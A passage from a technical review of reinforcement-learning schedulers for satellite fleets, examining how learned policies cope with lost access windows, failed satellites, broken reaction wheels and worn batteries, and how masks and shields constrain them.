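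R = τ · (R_image + R_downlink) − P_battery − P_memory − P_station − P_target

The last two penalties apply when several satellites use the same station or target in the same slot. The fleet's reward is the sum of the individual satellites' rewards.

A policy that maximises reward will accept a penalty when the gain is larger. Suppose a downlink earns 500 points and emptying the battery loses 800. If the downlink is certain to empty the battery, the policy should learn to avoid it. But the simulator can also draw the charging and consumption rates at random. If the same downlink empties the battery only one time in ten, the expected penalty is 80 points, and the policy gains 420 on average by taking the risk. The equations also do not shut down a satellite with an empty battery, so it keeps operating and recharges at the next sunrise, whereas a real satellite might never restart.

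Stock and colleagues call the battery and memory penalties optional and do not state their size. They report the total reward, not how often a battery ran out. The reward axes of their charts run from zero down to −40,000 for the smallest fleet in the failure test and −2.5 million for the largest, so penalties evidently outweighed earnings in most runs. An operator would care a great deal whether satellites were running out of power or only competing for the same ground station, but the totals do not show which.

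### What happened when access windows disappeared

The comparison method was simulated annealing, which improves a complete schedule through random changes. A heuristic that chose actions at random was the lower reference. Without failures, the learned scheduler and annealing performed about equally well in simple scenarios. As the number of satellites rose towards 100, annealing performed better and took less computing time. Its results also varied the least from run to run.

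The researchers removed a growing proportion of the access windows and charted the results for losses of up to 80 per cent. They tested five scenarios: 4 satellites with 20 time slots, 10 with 20, 10 with 50, 50 with 50, and 100 with 50. In the smallest, the learned scheduler scored higher than the annealed schedule and still performed reasonably with half of the windows gone. With 10 satellites and 50 slots, annealing matched it at low failure rates, and above about 20 per cent the learned scheduler's score approached that of the random heuristic. With 50 or more satellites, the learned scheduler lost most of its advantage, and extra training did not noticeably improve its performance.

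The annealed schedule was at a disadvantage because nobody recomputed it. Suppose a satellite is scheduled to downlink at 10:00 and stay idle at 11:00, although a station is in view at both times. If the 10:00 window fails, the satellite still does nothing at 11:00. A learned policy will probably downlink at 11:00 if its inputs show a nearly full memory and a station in view. A satellite with a fixed schedule would also downlink then if it had one extra rule, "after a failed downlink, use the next available window". Rerunning the annealing was also realistic, because all the runs in the researchers' timing chart fit on an axis of 1,200 seconds. A new schedule would therefore have taken at most 20 minutes, less than a quarter of an orbit.

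The learned scheduler probably also had better information than a real satellite would. Its input includes whether a station is available in the current slot, and the mask uses the same information. If the simulator updates that input when it removes a window, the policy's input shows the failure before the policy acts. A real satellite may detect that a station is out of service only after turning towards it and getting no reply.

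However, the test may understate what reinforcement learning can do with a large fleet. The researchers trained each policy for only 5, 10, 15 or 20 episodes, whereas their router needed at least 15,000. If an episode is one pass through the scenario, 20 episodes of 50 slots give a policy 1,000 decisions to learn to control 100 satellites. The lack of improvement between 5 and 20 episodes is weak evidence of what 2,000 would achieve.

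"Approached random" is also hard to interpret. When most of the windows are gone, doing nothing is the only permitted action in most slots, so good and bad schedulers behave alike. A better measure would divide each score by the best score possible with the remaining windows. Exact solvers could calculate that best score for the case with 4 satellites.

The paper's abstract says that reinforcement learning "offers enhanced flexibility, scalability, and generalizability" and that the findings point to "more adaptive, robust, and cost-effective solutions". The scheduling experiment supports the claim of flexibility for small fleets, compared with a fixed schedule. It contradicts the claim of scalability, because annealing scaled better. The paper's discussion is more cautious than its abstract and recommends annealing for large networks. For an operator who loses one contact in fifty, the most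 relevant results are those at low failure rates, where annealing was already competitive with 10 satellites and 50 slots.

### Comparisons with methods that replan

An experiment on building a fleet shows how much the choice of replanner matters. Leuridan, Fang and Abdin (2026), in *Offline Approximate Value Iteration*, trained a policy to decide when to launch satellites and when to raise them to their final orbits. Each launch had a 10 per cent chance of failing, and satellites could also be lost in their first orbit or on the way up. The policy was compared with two planners that optimised a plan for the next 12 months, carried out the first part, and then planned again from the actual state of the fleet. One planner had the same constraints as the learned policy, while the other used a simpler model that left out some of them, including the slow drift of satellites between orbital planes.

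| Method | Cost, 16 satellites | Cost, 150 satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | $521 million | $8,493 million |
| Replanner, same constraints | $556 million | $10,951 million |
| Replanner, simpler model | $485 million | $8,005 million |

The replanners' figures are averages over 50 simulated deployments. The learned policy's costs were 6 per cent lower than the first replanner's for the small fleet and 22 per cent lower for the large one. But they were 7 and 6 per cent higher, respectively, than those of the simpler replanner, which also finished sooner. The simpler replanner had an easier problem, so its lower costs do not prove that replanning is better. Still, Leuridan and colleagues state in their abstract that their costs are lower than those of "a rolling-horizon baseline", which is true of only one of the two they tested.

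Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TopoAgent*, argue that offline optimisation works well if the requests and access windows are known in advance, but that repeating it for every new request takes a lot of computation. In their design, a learned policy chooses a path through satellite, gateway and beam, and a conventional program then assigns that path a time. The design completed 74.7 per cent of missions over five random seeds. The time available for daily scheduling falls somewhere between this case and fleet deployment, where a planner has weeks.

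*Toward Automated Operational Assist in Satellite Fleet Management via Organizational MARL* (Soulé, 2026) benchmarks learned controllers against conventional ones that respond while the simulation runs. Eight simulated satellites observe targets, relay data, save power, change orbit or scan for cyberattacks. One conventional controller follows fixed rules, such as observing the most important target first. Another periodically reassigns the satellites to observing or relaying, considering energy and links. The learned controllers include one trained on reward alone and several whose designers gave each satellite a role, such as observer, relay or safety guard, with permitted and required actions.

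Over at least ten random seeds per method, the rules avoided mission collapse in 64 per cent of episodes, the periodic planner in 72 per cent, the controller trained on reward alone in 79 per cent, and the best controller with roles in 91 per cent. This is stronger evidence for learning than ConstellAI offers, because all the methods could react. However, the planner was simplified, and a full optimiser might have done better.

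The benchmark's stress tests make links drop more often, increase cyberattacks and cut the energy supply. Satellites can run out of energy and die, but no test removes a working one. Soulé also gives each method a robustness score without defining how it is calculated. The best overall controller scored 0.84, against 0.82 for the one trained on reward alone, a difference smaller than the reported spread between seeds. Roles clearly improved the results in general, but their benefit under stress is therefore uncertain. The score fell to 0.71 when the roles were very strict, presumably because a satellite that may only observe cannot take over as a relay.

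In one benchmark episode, the fleet failed in a way that checking satellites individually could miss. While links were failing, two satellites trained on reward alone kept observing. Their memories filled, and the data reached the ground late. After an operator intervened, one switched to relaying and the other to protecting itself, and deliveries recovered.

Learning can also assist a conventional optimiser instead of making the schedule. *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Evolutionary Policy Optimization for Preference-Adjustable Heterogeneous Agile Earth Observation Satellite* (2026) uses a learned component to steer an evolutionary search, and reports better schedules than those from the methods it was compared with. The method plans offline with access windows fixed in advance and does not explicitly model disturbances, so the results do not cover failures.

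### Giving a lost satellite's tasks to others

When a whole satellite fails, the fleet loses that satellite's capacity as well as its access windows, and another satellite has to take over its tasks. In an early experiment on this problem, *Reinforcement Learning-enabled Satellite Constellation Reconfiguration and Retasking for Mission-Critical Applications*, El Alami and Rawat (2024) simulated a GPS constellation of 24 satellites. Each satellite had a position, an energy level, a number of tasks and a status of 1 (working) or 0 (failed). Satellites failed at random, and the failure probability increased from the hundredth training episode.

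When satellite j fails, a fixed formula divides its tasks T_j among the satellites that still work. Each of them then has

T_i′ = T_i + T_j / (number of working satellites)

When a satellite fails, a rule divides its tasks equally among the others. If 24 satellites have 10 tasks each and one fails, each of the other 23 receives 0.43 of a task. The learned controller only improves this distribution afterwards, by choosing one satellite to send tasks and another to receive them. It loses points if either has failed. Its input includes every satellite's status, so it never has to handle an undetected failure.

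The researchers compared load balancing, which spreads the work evenly, with four learning algorithms: Q-learning, a deep Q-network, policy gradient and PPO. The deep Q-network replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network. Policy gradient works like PPO but without the limit on how much each update can change the policy.

| Method | Average reward | Tasks completed | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
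| Load balancing | 25.75 | 18% | 1.000 s |
| Q-learning | 37.6 | 26% | 0.990 s |
| Policy gradient | 43.49 | 34.25% | 0.985 s |
| Deep Q-network | 86.5 | 39.6% | 0.907 s |
| PPO | 79 | 48% | 0.923 s |

PPO completed more than two and a half times as many tasks as load balancing, but it still left over half of all tasks unfinished. El Alami and Rawat give no results for a fleet without failures, so the unfinished tasks could be due to broken satellites or to too much work. They do not report the failure probability, the number of random seeds or any error bars. The deep Q-network earned the highest reward but completed fewer tasks than PPO, so the reward does not closely track the result an operator wants.

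Response time covers detecting the failure, reassigning the tasks and reconfiguring the fleet. It differs by less than a tenth of a second between the methods. A computer can divide tasks evenly in almost no time, so the full second for load balancing probably comes from assumptions in the simulator.

The comparison does not include an optimiser, a replanner or a simple rule such as "move a task from the busiest satellite to the one with the most spare capacity". Learning therefore beat only the one weak alternative that was tested. The model also differs greatly from real GPS satellites, whose main job is to broadcast timing signals continuously. Another satellite cannot take over that job by accepting tasks, because receivers need signals from different parts of the sky.

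*A Decentralized Framework for Resource-Constrained Task Redistribution* (Reid, Reliford and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule-based method of the kind missing from that comparison. It models satellites as waiters in a restaurant. Five waiters circulate through seven sections, but all 100 tasks are in section 6, where a waiter can stay for at most 15 minutes before a 90-minute break. This represents a satellite that passes over a region briefly on each orbit. Each waiter has 500 units of memory, and each task takes between 5 and 50. Managers in three of the sections occasionally free some memory, as ground stations do when they receive data.

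After the first quarter of a simulated day, the program permanently removes one satellite. It then sorts that satellite's tasks and all unassigned tasks by priority. For each task, it excludes any satellite without enough memory and ranks the rest by how full their memory is. It breaks ties by distance from section 6, then by ability, then by number of waiting tasks. Two satellites will seldom have exactly the same memory use, so these tie-breakers will rarely affect the choice. For example, a satellite with 60.0 per cent of its memory in use gets the task ahead of one with 60.2 per cent that is already in section 6.

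In the reported run, the waiters completed 66 of the 100 tasks over the whole simulated day, including the hours before the loss. They completed 34 of the 40 high-priority tasks, 14 of the 30 medium-priority tasks and 18 of the 30 low-priority tasks. They may have completed more low-priority than medium-priority tasks because a waiter with time to spare takes the task from either group that needs the least memory.

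Some tasks could not be placed because every remaining waiter was too full. By a rough calculation, 100 tasks would need about 2,275 of the original 2,500 units if the four task sizes were equally common. The loss leaves 2,000 units, so about 12 tasks would not fit until other work had finished. A redistribution rule, whether learned or written by hand, can change which tasks are left out but cannot remove that limit.

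Reid and colleagues mention large-scale simulation in their abstract, but their figures come from a single run with five agents and no comparison method. They report no run in which every agent stayed, so readers cannot tell how many of the 34 unfinished tasks the loss caused. They also call the method decentralised, although the redistribution step needs the memory state of every agent and the task list of the lost agent. In orbit, a dead satellite cannot send its list, so another satellite or the ground would need an up-to-date copy. The researchers plan to use their rules as a benchmark for reinforcement learning, and El Alami and Rawat's results would be easier to judge against a similar benchmark.

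### A central policy or a copy on every satellite

Losing a satellite also causes a problem for a central policy, because the policy's input describes the whole fleet. ConstellAI's network takes the slot length and five numbers for each satellite: battery charge, memory use, the target in view, the station in view and whether the satellite is in sunlight. The input is therefore 21 numbers for 4 satellites and 501 for 100. After a satellite fails, the network still requires five numbers for it.

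The engineer could fill a lost satellite's inputs with zeros, but those values would also describe a satellite with an empty battery and an empty memory, in darkness, with nothing in view. Training may never have included that combination, and it could change the actions chosen for healthy satellites. Repeating the last known values avoids the unfamiliar input but makes the lost satellite appear to still work. Removing the inputs changes the input size, so an ordinary network would need to be redesigned and retrained. Stock and colleagues removed access windows rather than satellites, so their test does not show which of these choices works best. Removing every window of one satellite would have come close to testing its loss.

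One solution is a graph-based policy, which *On-Orbit Space AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for fleets, calls a natural choice when each satellite's neighbours change. The policy processes the information from each neighbour with the same small network and combines the results, for example by averaging them, so it can accept three neighbours as easily as four. Engineers would still need to test separately whether it makes good decisions in the smaller fleet.

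In Herrmann and colleagues' scheduler, each satellite runs a copy of the same policy, which receives only that satellite's condition and next few targets. If one satellite dies, the others' inputs keep the same size and meaning. The satellites also share targets, so one can photograph a target that another has missed. Herrmann and colleagues ran the policy in fleets of 4 to 40 satellites in one orbit without retraining it. However, they spaced the satellites evenly and fixed their number at the start of each run, so they did not test losing one midway, which would leave a gap in the orbit.

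Their results on communication help predict the effect of such a gap. Without communication, fewer than 10 per cent of the images from 40 satellites with 200 targets were unique, meaning that no other image covered the same target. Even with perfect communication, only about 50 to 80 per cent of the images from 40 satellites were unique, because the satellites share which targets they have photographed but not which they intend to photograph, so several could choose the same target at the same moment. A large fleet with few targets therefore has spare capacity, and losing one satellite should reduce the number of targets photographed by less than that satellite's share of the images.

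Losing a satellite can matter more in a fleet that relies on direct links between satellites. Herrmann and colleagues calculate that ten or more satellites, evenly spaced in one orbit at an altitude of 500 kilometres, always have line of sight to their neighbours. This corresponds to a maximum separation of about 39 degrees. Ten satellites are 36 degrees apart, so losing one opens a gap of 72 degrees and breaks the ring. The other nine still form a chain, but a second loss elsewhere can split it in two. With 20 satellites, the spacing is 18 degrees, so any single loss leaves a gap of only 36 degrees and the ring survives. It breaks if two adjacent satellites fail. A failure test should therefore vary which satellites fail as well as how many.

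The researchers also tried a central optimiser that assigned each target to one satellite, while the learned policy managed power, memory and the reaction wheels. This worked better for most fleets of up to ten satellites in one orbit, but letting satellites share targets worked better for 30 or more. If a satellite were lost, its targets would be unassigned until the optimiser ran again. The optimiser took 0.73 seconds on average for 4 satellites and 200 targets, and 170 seconds for 40 satellites and 3,200 targets, so the wait for the next contact with the ground would often be longer than the calculation. The genetic algorithm they used as a conventional baseline took up to 17 hours on 64 processor cores for only four satellites and still scored lower than the learned policy.

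Giving each satellite a copy of the policy removes the dependence on one central controller, which *Satellite Intelligence* (2026), a survey of distributed AI in orbit, describes as a bottleneck for large fleets. But the survey also warns that information may be out of date by the time a satellite acts on it. Suppose a satellite photographs a wildfire, reports the target as photographed, and fails before downlinking the image. The other satellites may then skip the target even though the image never reached the ground. The fleet could avoid this by returning a target to the shared list if no downlink follows within a set time. To test this, engineers would have to remove a satellite mid-run, while it still holds images it has not downlinked.

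## On-board schedulers with failed or worn parts

A satellite with a broken reaction wheel or a worn battery can often keep working, but its scheduler has to allow for the damage. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder have tested learned schedulers for such satellites, all in simulation. Their simulator, unlike ConstellAI's, calculates how quickly the satellite can turn and how much power its wheels use, so a damaged wheel can make an action fail.

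### How the reaction-wheel tests worked

In *Enhancing Fault Resilience in RL-Based Satellite Autonomous Task Scheduling*, Nagano and Schaub simulated one imaging satellite in Basilisk, a program that models spacecraft motion and power. The 330-kilogram satellite circles the Earth every 95 minutes at an altitude of 500 kilometres. Three of its reaction wheels line up with its three axes and a fourth is tilted, so any three can point the satellite in any direction.

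At each decision, the policy can photograph one of the next 32 targets, or spend a minute charging the battery or desaturating the wheels. A successful image earns a reward equal to the target's priority, a number between 0 and 1. A run ends in failure if the battery is empty or a wheel reaches its maximum speed, and otherwise stops after three orbits (4.75 hours). Training included no penalty for failure, so the only incentive to avoid it was the loss of future rewards.

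The tests covered four types of fault:

- An uncontrollable wheel receives practically no power and turns freely.
- A power limit holds one wheel to between 0.001 and 10 watts.
- Extra friction in one wheel is 10 to 1,000 times the normal amount.
- An encoder fault affects the sensor that measures a wheel's speed, which either stops reporting or keeps reporting its first value.

Every fault was present from the start of the run, when the battery was at least 40 per cent full and no wheel was spinning above 60 per cent of its maximum speed. The results therefore don't cover a wheel that fails when the satellite is already short of power. The simulator would have allowed such a test, since AVS Lab's *Fault Environment Example*, public code for the same software, lets the user choose when a power fault begins and whether it affects one wheel or all of them.

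For each fault, the researchers used the same 50 random seeds with seven different numbers of targets, from 1,000 to 10,000, which makes 350 runs. They compared each faulty run with the healthy run that had the same seed:

ΔR = (R_faulty − R_healthy) / (average R_healthy)

They reported survival separately, as the share of runs that lasted all three orbits. Survival also affects reward, since a satellite lost after one orbit earns nothing in the other two. In nearly all the tests, a shield forced the satellite to charge or desaturate when it neared its limits.

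### What the faults did to a policy trained without them

The baseline policy was trained with curriculum learning, which changes the training conditions in a planned order. During training, the battery's capacity shrank from 160 to 64 watt-hours and the outside force that turns the satellite grew, but no wheel faults occurred. On a healthy satellite, the policy completed all 350 runs with the shield and lost the satellite in one of 350 runs without it. This difference is too small to show that the shield helped.

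An uncontrollable wheel did the most harm. Judging by the range of the charts, the policy lost roughly 70 to 100 per cent of its reward, and in the worst cases most of its runs ended early. Wheels 1 and 2, which turn the satellite across and along its path, do most of the turning, and losing either was worse than losing one of the others. Many attempts to charge failed because the satellite could not turn its solar panels towards the Sun. The remaining three wheels could have done this, but the attitude controller probably kept assigning the dead wheel a share of every turn.

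The effect of a power limit follows from simple mechanics. A wheel's power is its torque multiplied by its speed of rotation. At 900 revolutions per minute, 10 watts allows a torque of about 0.1 newton-metres, half the wheel's maximum, but 0.01 watts allows only 0.0001. The shortest time in which a satellite with moment of inertia I can turn through an angle θ, starting and ending at rest, with torque τ is

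t = 2·√(θ·I / τ)

With a moment of inertia of about 100 kg·m², a 30-degree turn takes about 45 seconds at the 10-watt limit and 24 minutes at 0.01 watts, even ignoring friction. A charging action lasts one minute, which fits the result that survival fell sharply at 0.01 watts and below, while milder limits mainly reduced the number of images taken.

A similar calculation explains the results for friction. The normal friction torque is 0.0005 newton-metres, and the motor can produce at most 0.2:

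| Friction, compared with normal | Friction torque (N·m) | Torque left to speed up the wheel (N·m) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.005 | 0.195 |
| 100 times | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 300 times | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 400 times | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1,000 times | 0.5 | 0 |

The policy's reward declined gradually as friction rose to 300 times its normal level, and collapsed at 400 times. Friction reduced survival much less than an uncontrollable wheel did, and the friction chart shows no survival rate below 95 per cent.

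Encoder faults had almost no effect, and no run ended in failure. The attitude controller commands torque, so it does not need the wheel's speed. The earlier study by Nagano and Schaub, which used a policy trained only in nominal conditions, found slightly more losses with encoder faults because a wrong reading sometimes prevented the satellite from desaturating its wheels.

That study also tested reduced battery capacity. Survival was clearly worse once capacity fell to 40 per cent of normal. At or below that level, at least 98 per cent of failures happened in the Earth's shadow, where a satellite with a weak battery runs out of power. With a wheel limited to 0.01 watts or less, the satellite could not turn and could run out of power anywhere in its orbit. Only about a third of those failures happened in shadow, which is what chance would produce, since the satellite spends roughly a third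 of each orbit there.

The weak battery is hard for the policy to detect because the policy's input is the charge as a fraction of the battery's current capacity. A reading of 20 per cent normally means 32 watt-hours, but with 40 per cent of the capacity left, it means 12.8. The satellite's base load uses about 12 watt-hours during a pass through Earth's shadow, which leaves almost nothing for the wheels and the camera.

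### Training with broken wheels

Nagano and Schaub then trained new policies on a mixture of episodes. Half had no fault, and in the other half one of the four wheels, chosen at random, was uncontrollable. The policies differed in what they could find out about the fault:

| Policy | Survival with a dead wheel | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No fault information | Higher than the baseline's | Generally lower, especially on a healthy satellite |
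| No fault information, with a memory of earlier steps | Slow to learn to charge | Slow to improve |
| Told that a wheel has failed | Much higher than the baseline's | Higher |
| Told which wheel has failed | Similar to being told only that a wheel has failed | Highest |

The policy without fault information learned that desaturating helps little when a wheel has failed, and that charging often keeps the satellite working. But it could not distinguish damaged satellites from healthy ones, so it also charged too often on healthy ones.

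An invented example shows why. Suppose that at some moment, taking a picture instead of charging gains 3 points on a healthy satellite but loses 5 on a damaged one, because the battery may run out later. If half of all satellites are damaged, taking the picture changes the expected score by

0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 5 = −1

so the policy learns to charge. If it knows the satellite's condition, it can take the picture on a healthy satellite and charge on a damaged one. The result also depends on how common faults are in training. If only one satellite in a thousand were damaged, the expected gain would be almost 3 points, and a policy without fault information would take the picture every time. Training with faults in half the episodes prepares a policy for a fleet in which half the satellites have a dead wheel.

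A recurrent network could in principle infer the fault because it carries a memory from one decision to the next. It might detect, for example, that a wheel's speed doesn't change when the satellite tries to turn. Nagano and Schaub used a common type, the long short-term memory (LSTM) network. It prioritised images over charging for most of its training and began to charge effectively only near the limit of 30 million steps. They left the network's own settings at the software's defaults and say that longer training and tuning might help. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well a properly tuned network with memory would handle the fault.

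Telling the policy which wheel had failed helped most because the best action depends on the wheel. A policy that receives only a general fault signal tends to choose charging, which is the safe option. If the signal also identifies the wheel, the policy can learn when pictures are still worth attempting and spend less time on desaturation, which can't remove momentum from the failed wheel. The charts show increases in reward of up to about 1,250 per cent over the baseline, but the baseline earned very little in these cases. If it had kept 5 per cent of its normal reward, an increase of 1,000 per cent would restore the satellite to only 55 per cent of normal.

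### Switching off the failed wheel

If the satellite knows which wheel has failed, it can also switch that wheel off and let the other three do the work. Nagano and Schaub tried this with the baseline policy, without any further training, and compared it with the policy that had trained with faults and knew which wheel had failed:

| Failed wheel | Reward | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (across the path) | Similar | Fault-trained policy better |
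| 2 (along the path) | Similar | Fault-trained policy better |
| 3 | Fault-trained policy better | Similar |
| 4 (tilted) | Fault-trained policy better | Similar |

Fault training was never clearly worse on either measure, but a simple engineering remedy came close to it on half of them. Most of the large improvement over the untreated baseline therefore doesn't require fault training. A policy trained for a satellite with three working wheels might do better than either. Nagano and Schaub accept that this could work but consider it too specific to one type of fault. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control* (2025) takes such a specific approach, but to pointing a satellite rather than scheduling its work. It uses one learned controller for normal operation and nine for actuator failures, all tested with hardware in the loop.

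Switching off the faulty wheel and telling the policy about it both require a detector that identifies the right wheel. In these tests the information was always correct and available immediately, so they don't show what happens if the report arrives an hour late or names a healthy wheel. A policy told that a healthy wheel is faulty might avoid useful actions, and switching that wheel off would leave the satellite with only two working wheels.

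Nagano and Schaub also describe only one trained policy for each method, and another training run could change the ranking where the results are close. The baseline's training episodes lasted 15 orbits instead of three and started from a wider range of battery charges and wheel speeds. A policy trained like the new ones but without faults would have isolated the effect of the faults better.

### Why mixed training did worse under severe friction

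Real faults vary in type and severity, so the researchers trained another policy on a mixture. A quarter of its episodes had no fault, and the rest were split equally among power limits, friction and encoder faults. The policy's inputs identified the faulty wheel but not the type or severity of the fault.

Under power limits, this policy generally earned more reward and survived more often than the baseline. It also earned more reward under mild friction, but when friction reached 400 or 1,000 times the normal level, it lost more satellites, especially with many targets. Nagano and Schaub suggest that the baseline's caution helped when the fault was severe but was a drawback when it was mild. They also warn that a policy may adapt to the faults it meets most often and neglect rare, serious ones.

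In training, a third of the reported faults were encoder faults, which hardly affect the satellite, and many of the others were mild. The policy could therefore learn that it should usually keep taking pictures after a warning about wheel 1.

The paper does not state how the program chose the friction severity between 10 and 1,000, which determines how rare severe friction was in training. If every value was equally likely, about 60 per cent of the friction episodes, or 15 per cent of all episodes, had a severity of 400 or above. If the program chose values on a logarithmic scale, so that 10–100 and 100–1,000 were equally likely, the figures were about 20 per cent and 5 per cent. Severe friction would be rare only in the second case, so readers can't tell whether rarity explains the result. Repeating the training with more episodes of severe friction, or with the severity as an input, would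 help to show whether it does.

Under encoder faults, the policy earned considerably more reward than the baseline. Nagano and Schaub attribute the gain to the baseline's excessive caution, which reduced its reward even on a healthy satellite, so the gain is not evidence that the policy handled faults well. They also did not test the mixed-fault policy with a completely uncontrollable wheel, so no policy trained with faults was tested on all four fault types.

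### What 350 clean runs say about a year

The baseline's perfect record on a healthy satellite covers 350 runs of three orbits. If the runs are independent, the bound of 3/n gives a failure probability of at most about 0.86 per cent per run, with 95 per cent confidence. That sounds reassuring, but a year contains about 1,844 periods of three orbits. With a failure probability p in each, the chance of surviving the year is

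(1 − p)^1844

With p at 0.86 per cent, this is less than one in a million. The true figure may be far better, but 350 runs can't show it. To support 99 per cent survival over a year, p must be no more than about 0.01/1,844, or 5.4 in a million, and a tester would need

3 / 0.0000054 ≈ 550,000

clean runs of the same length. Even a few failures change the picture. The mixed-fault policy failed in 3 of the 1,050 runs of the encoder test, a group that includes runs without a fault. At that rate, about one satellite in 200 would survive a year.

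Counting simulated satellite-years makes tests of different lengths easier to compare. If the risk stays constant, demonstrating 99 per cent yearly survival takes about 300 satellite-years without a loss, however the tester divides them into runs. The 350 runs total only 0.19 satellite-years, or ten weeks.

But longer runs can also reveal problems that short ones miss. Every three-orbit run starts with a fairly full battery and wheels well below their limit, whereas a satellite in orbit continues in whatever state the previous three orbits left it. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub, in *Performance Evaluation of Shielded Neural Networks for Autonomous Agile Earth Observing Satellites*, ran a very similar satellite for 90 orbits, or about six days. Without a shield, a policy that only took pictures and sent data lasted 2.38 orbits on average. A three-orbit test is therefore only slightly longer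 than the average survival time of a satellite that never chooses to charge.

Another of their policies, trained in nominal three-orbit episodes, did learn to charge, but only 49.8 per cent of its runs without a shield lasted 90 orbits. Nagano and Schaub found one loss in 350 three-orbit runs without a shield, and at that rate about 92 per cent of runs would last 90 orbits. The policies were trained differently, so the length of the test may explain only part of the gap. A third policy, trained with a stronger outside force and protected by a shield, survived every 90-orbit run. The reported percentages imply about 600 runs for each shield.

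| Evidence | Satellite-years without a loss | Yearly survival it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Nagano and Schaub, healthy satellite with shield | 0.19 | Less than one in a million |
| Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub, third policy with one shield | 9.8 | 74% |
| Needed to support 99% | 300 | 99% |
| Needed to match the loss rate estimated from SpaceX's report | 4,300 | 99.93% |

These figures are for a healthy satellite, and they assume that the simulator is right and that the satellite doesn't wear out. After a wheel fails, the scheduler may only have to keep the satellite alive until the operators can respond. If that takes a day, about 300 day-long runs, each starting at the fault and ending with the satellite intact, would support a claim of 99 per cent survival. That is much more manageable than testing for a whole year, and the three-orbit fault tests are already a fifth of the necessary length.

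### Training for worn parts

Wear usually develops over months, so testing for it requires long runs. In *Improving Robustness of Autonomous Spacecraft Scheduling Using Curriculum Learning*, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub trained 114 policies and tested them in runs up to 125 times longer than the shortest training episodes. The simulated satellite has three reaction wheels, with no spare, and scans the ground directly below it. Every three minutes, the policy chooses to scan, charge, downlink or desaturate the wheels. The reward is the fraction of the run spent scanning, so a perfect run scores one point. Losing the satellite subtracts one point.

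The researchers made training harder by reducing the battery's capacity by 20, 40 or 60 per cent. In many cases they also increased the outside torque, to as much as six times the nominal value according to the text, or eight according to the labels on the charts. They compared four ways of presenting these conditions:

- A constant curriculum keeps training equally hard throughout.
- A direct curriculum starts with nominal conditions and becomes harder.
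- An inverse curriculum starts hard and returns to nominal conditions.
- Domain randomisation draws the conditions at random for each episode, in no particular order.

They expected a policy under the direct curriculum to learn to earn rewards before it learned to survive, and the reverse under the inverse curriculum. In either order, a policy may forget what it learned first. They trained every combination three times with different random seeds, so their comparisons are more reliable than comparisons between single policies.

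Each policy then completed 100 runs without a shield at each of four lengths (about 3, 14, 71 and 355 orbits), on a nominal satellite and again on a degraded one. The degraded satellite had half the battery capacity, a quarter less solar-panel efficiency and three times the outside torque. The policies trained with battery changes alone differed little in runs of up to 71 orbits, or nearly five days. Their differences became clear only at 355 orbits, or 23 days, so a five-day test might have made these policies look equally safe.

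On the degraded satellite, the policies trained without any of these methods failed in more than 40 per cent of the 23-day runs. Policies trained with a 20 per cent reduction in battery capacity also failed more than 40 per cent of the time with any of the three curricula. The best policies trained with only battery changes failed less than 30 per cent of the time, and most of those failures occurred because a wheel reached its maximum speed. Adding torque reduced failures at every level of difficulty with the direct curriculum but slightly increased them with the inverse curriculum, perhaps because the inverse curriculum ends in easy conditions.

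Extending the training episodes from about 3 to 14 orbits also cut the failure rate by more than half in some cases. The best case combined these longer episodes with the hardest direct curriculum and failed in less than 10 per cent of runs. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub don't expect ever-longer episodes to keep helping, because the same total number of training steps would then cover fewer episodes, and so fewer different starting conditions.

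They also tried starting episodes with the battery at any charge and the wheels at any speed up to their limit. This made most policies safer, but those trained with the hardest curricula became too cautious and earned less reward. Policies trained without a curriculum became safer and earned more reward. Training can therefore be too hard as well as too easy, and the right level depends on the satellite.

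None of the methods eliminated failures. In the longest runs, every case had at least one failure, even the nominal satellite. If the risk stayed constant, a failure rate of 10 per cent in 23 days would leave about 19 per cent of satellites after a year, and a rate of 40 per cent would leave fewer than one in 2,000. The researchers suggest adding a shield for real use.

### One policy on unequally worn satellites

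Satellites that start out identical wear at different rates, but an operator will probably want to give them all the same policy. To test this, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub simulated five satellites:

| Satellite | Battery capacity | Outside torque |
|---|---|---|
| EO-0 | 100% | 100% |
| EO-1 | 100% | 400% |
| EO-2 | 50% | 100% |
| EO-3 | 80% | 200% |
| EO-4 | falls from 100% to 40% | rises from 100% to 1,000% |

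The researchers used tests with the degraded satellite to choose the best policy trained with a curriculum and the best trained without one. In those tests, the curriculum policy survived for an average of 352 of the 355 orbits and the other policy for 313. Over 100 runs with the five satellites, the curriculum policy again had far fewer failures, and most of them came near the end. Its advantage was probably not just luck, because it held in conditions that had not been used to choose the policies. The satellites did not share targets or take over each other's work, so the experiment tests copies of a policy on five different satellites rather than cooperation within a fleet.

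A follow-up paper, *Improving Robustness of Autonomous Earth-Observing Spacecraft Using Training Environment Enhancements* (Mantovani and Schaub, 2026), reports 63 per cent fewer failures in a mixed fleet and a 2.8 per cent higher median reward. A reduction of that size could be from 40 failures per hundred satellites to 15, or from 4 to 1.5. Operators would need the absolute numbers and the length of the runs to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

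The policies in the original curriculum study received no information about battery health or outside torque, so they had to work acceptably on every satellite, whatever its condition. The researchers propose giving them this information in future. The wheel experiments suggest that this would let a policy act cautiously on a worn satellite without losing as many images on a healthy one, provided the satellite can measure its own wear accurately.

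## Limits placed around a learned controller, and how failures weaken them

No training method in the Colorado tests eliminated failures, so engineers also constrain a policy with limits that don't depend on what it has learned. These range from a filter of a few lines of code to a separate controller that takes over in an emergency. All of them rely on assumptions about how the satellite responds to commands, which a broken part can make false.

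### Masks and hand-written shields

An action mask works on the policy's last calculation. The network gives each action a score, and a standard formula makes each action's probability proportional to e^score. Suppose imaging scores 2, charging 1 and downlinking 0. Their probabilities are then about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. AVS Lab's *Shielded training with action masking and action replacement*, a public code example, applies a mask by changing each score to

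score + log(m)

where m is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so permitted scores stay the same. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, which gives a forbidden action a probability of zero. If the mask forbids imaging, charging rises to 73 per cent and downlinking to 27. NASA's Carruthers mission also uses masks with its learned scheduler.

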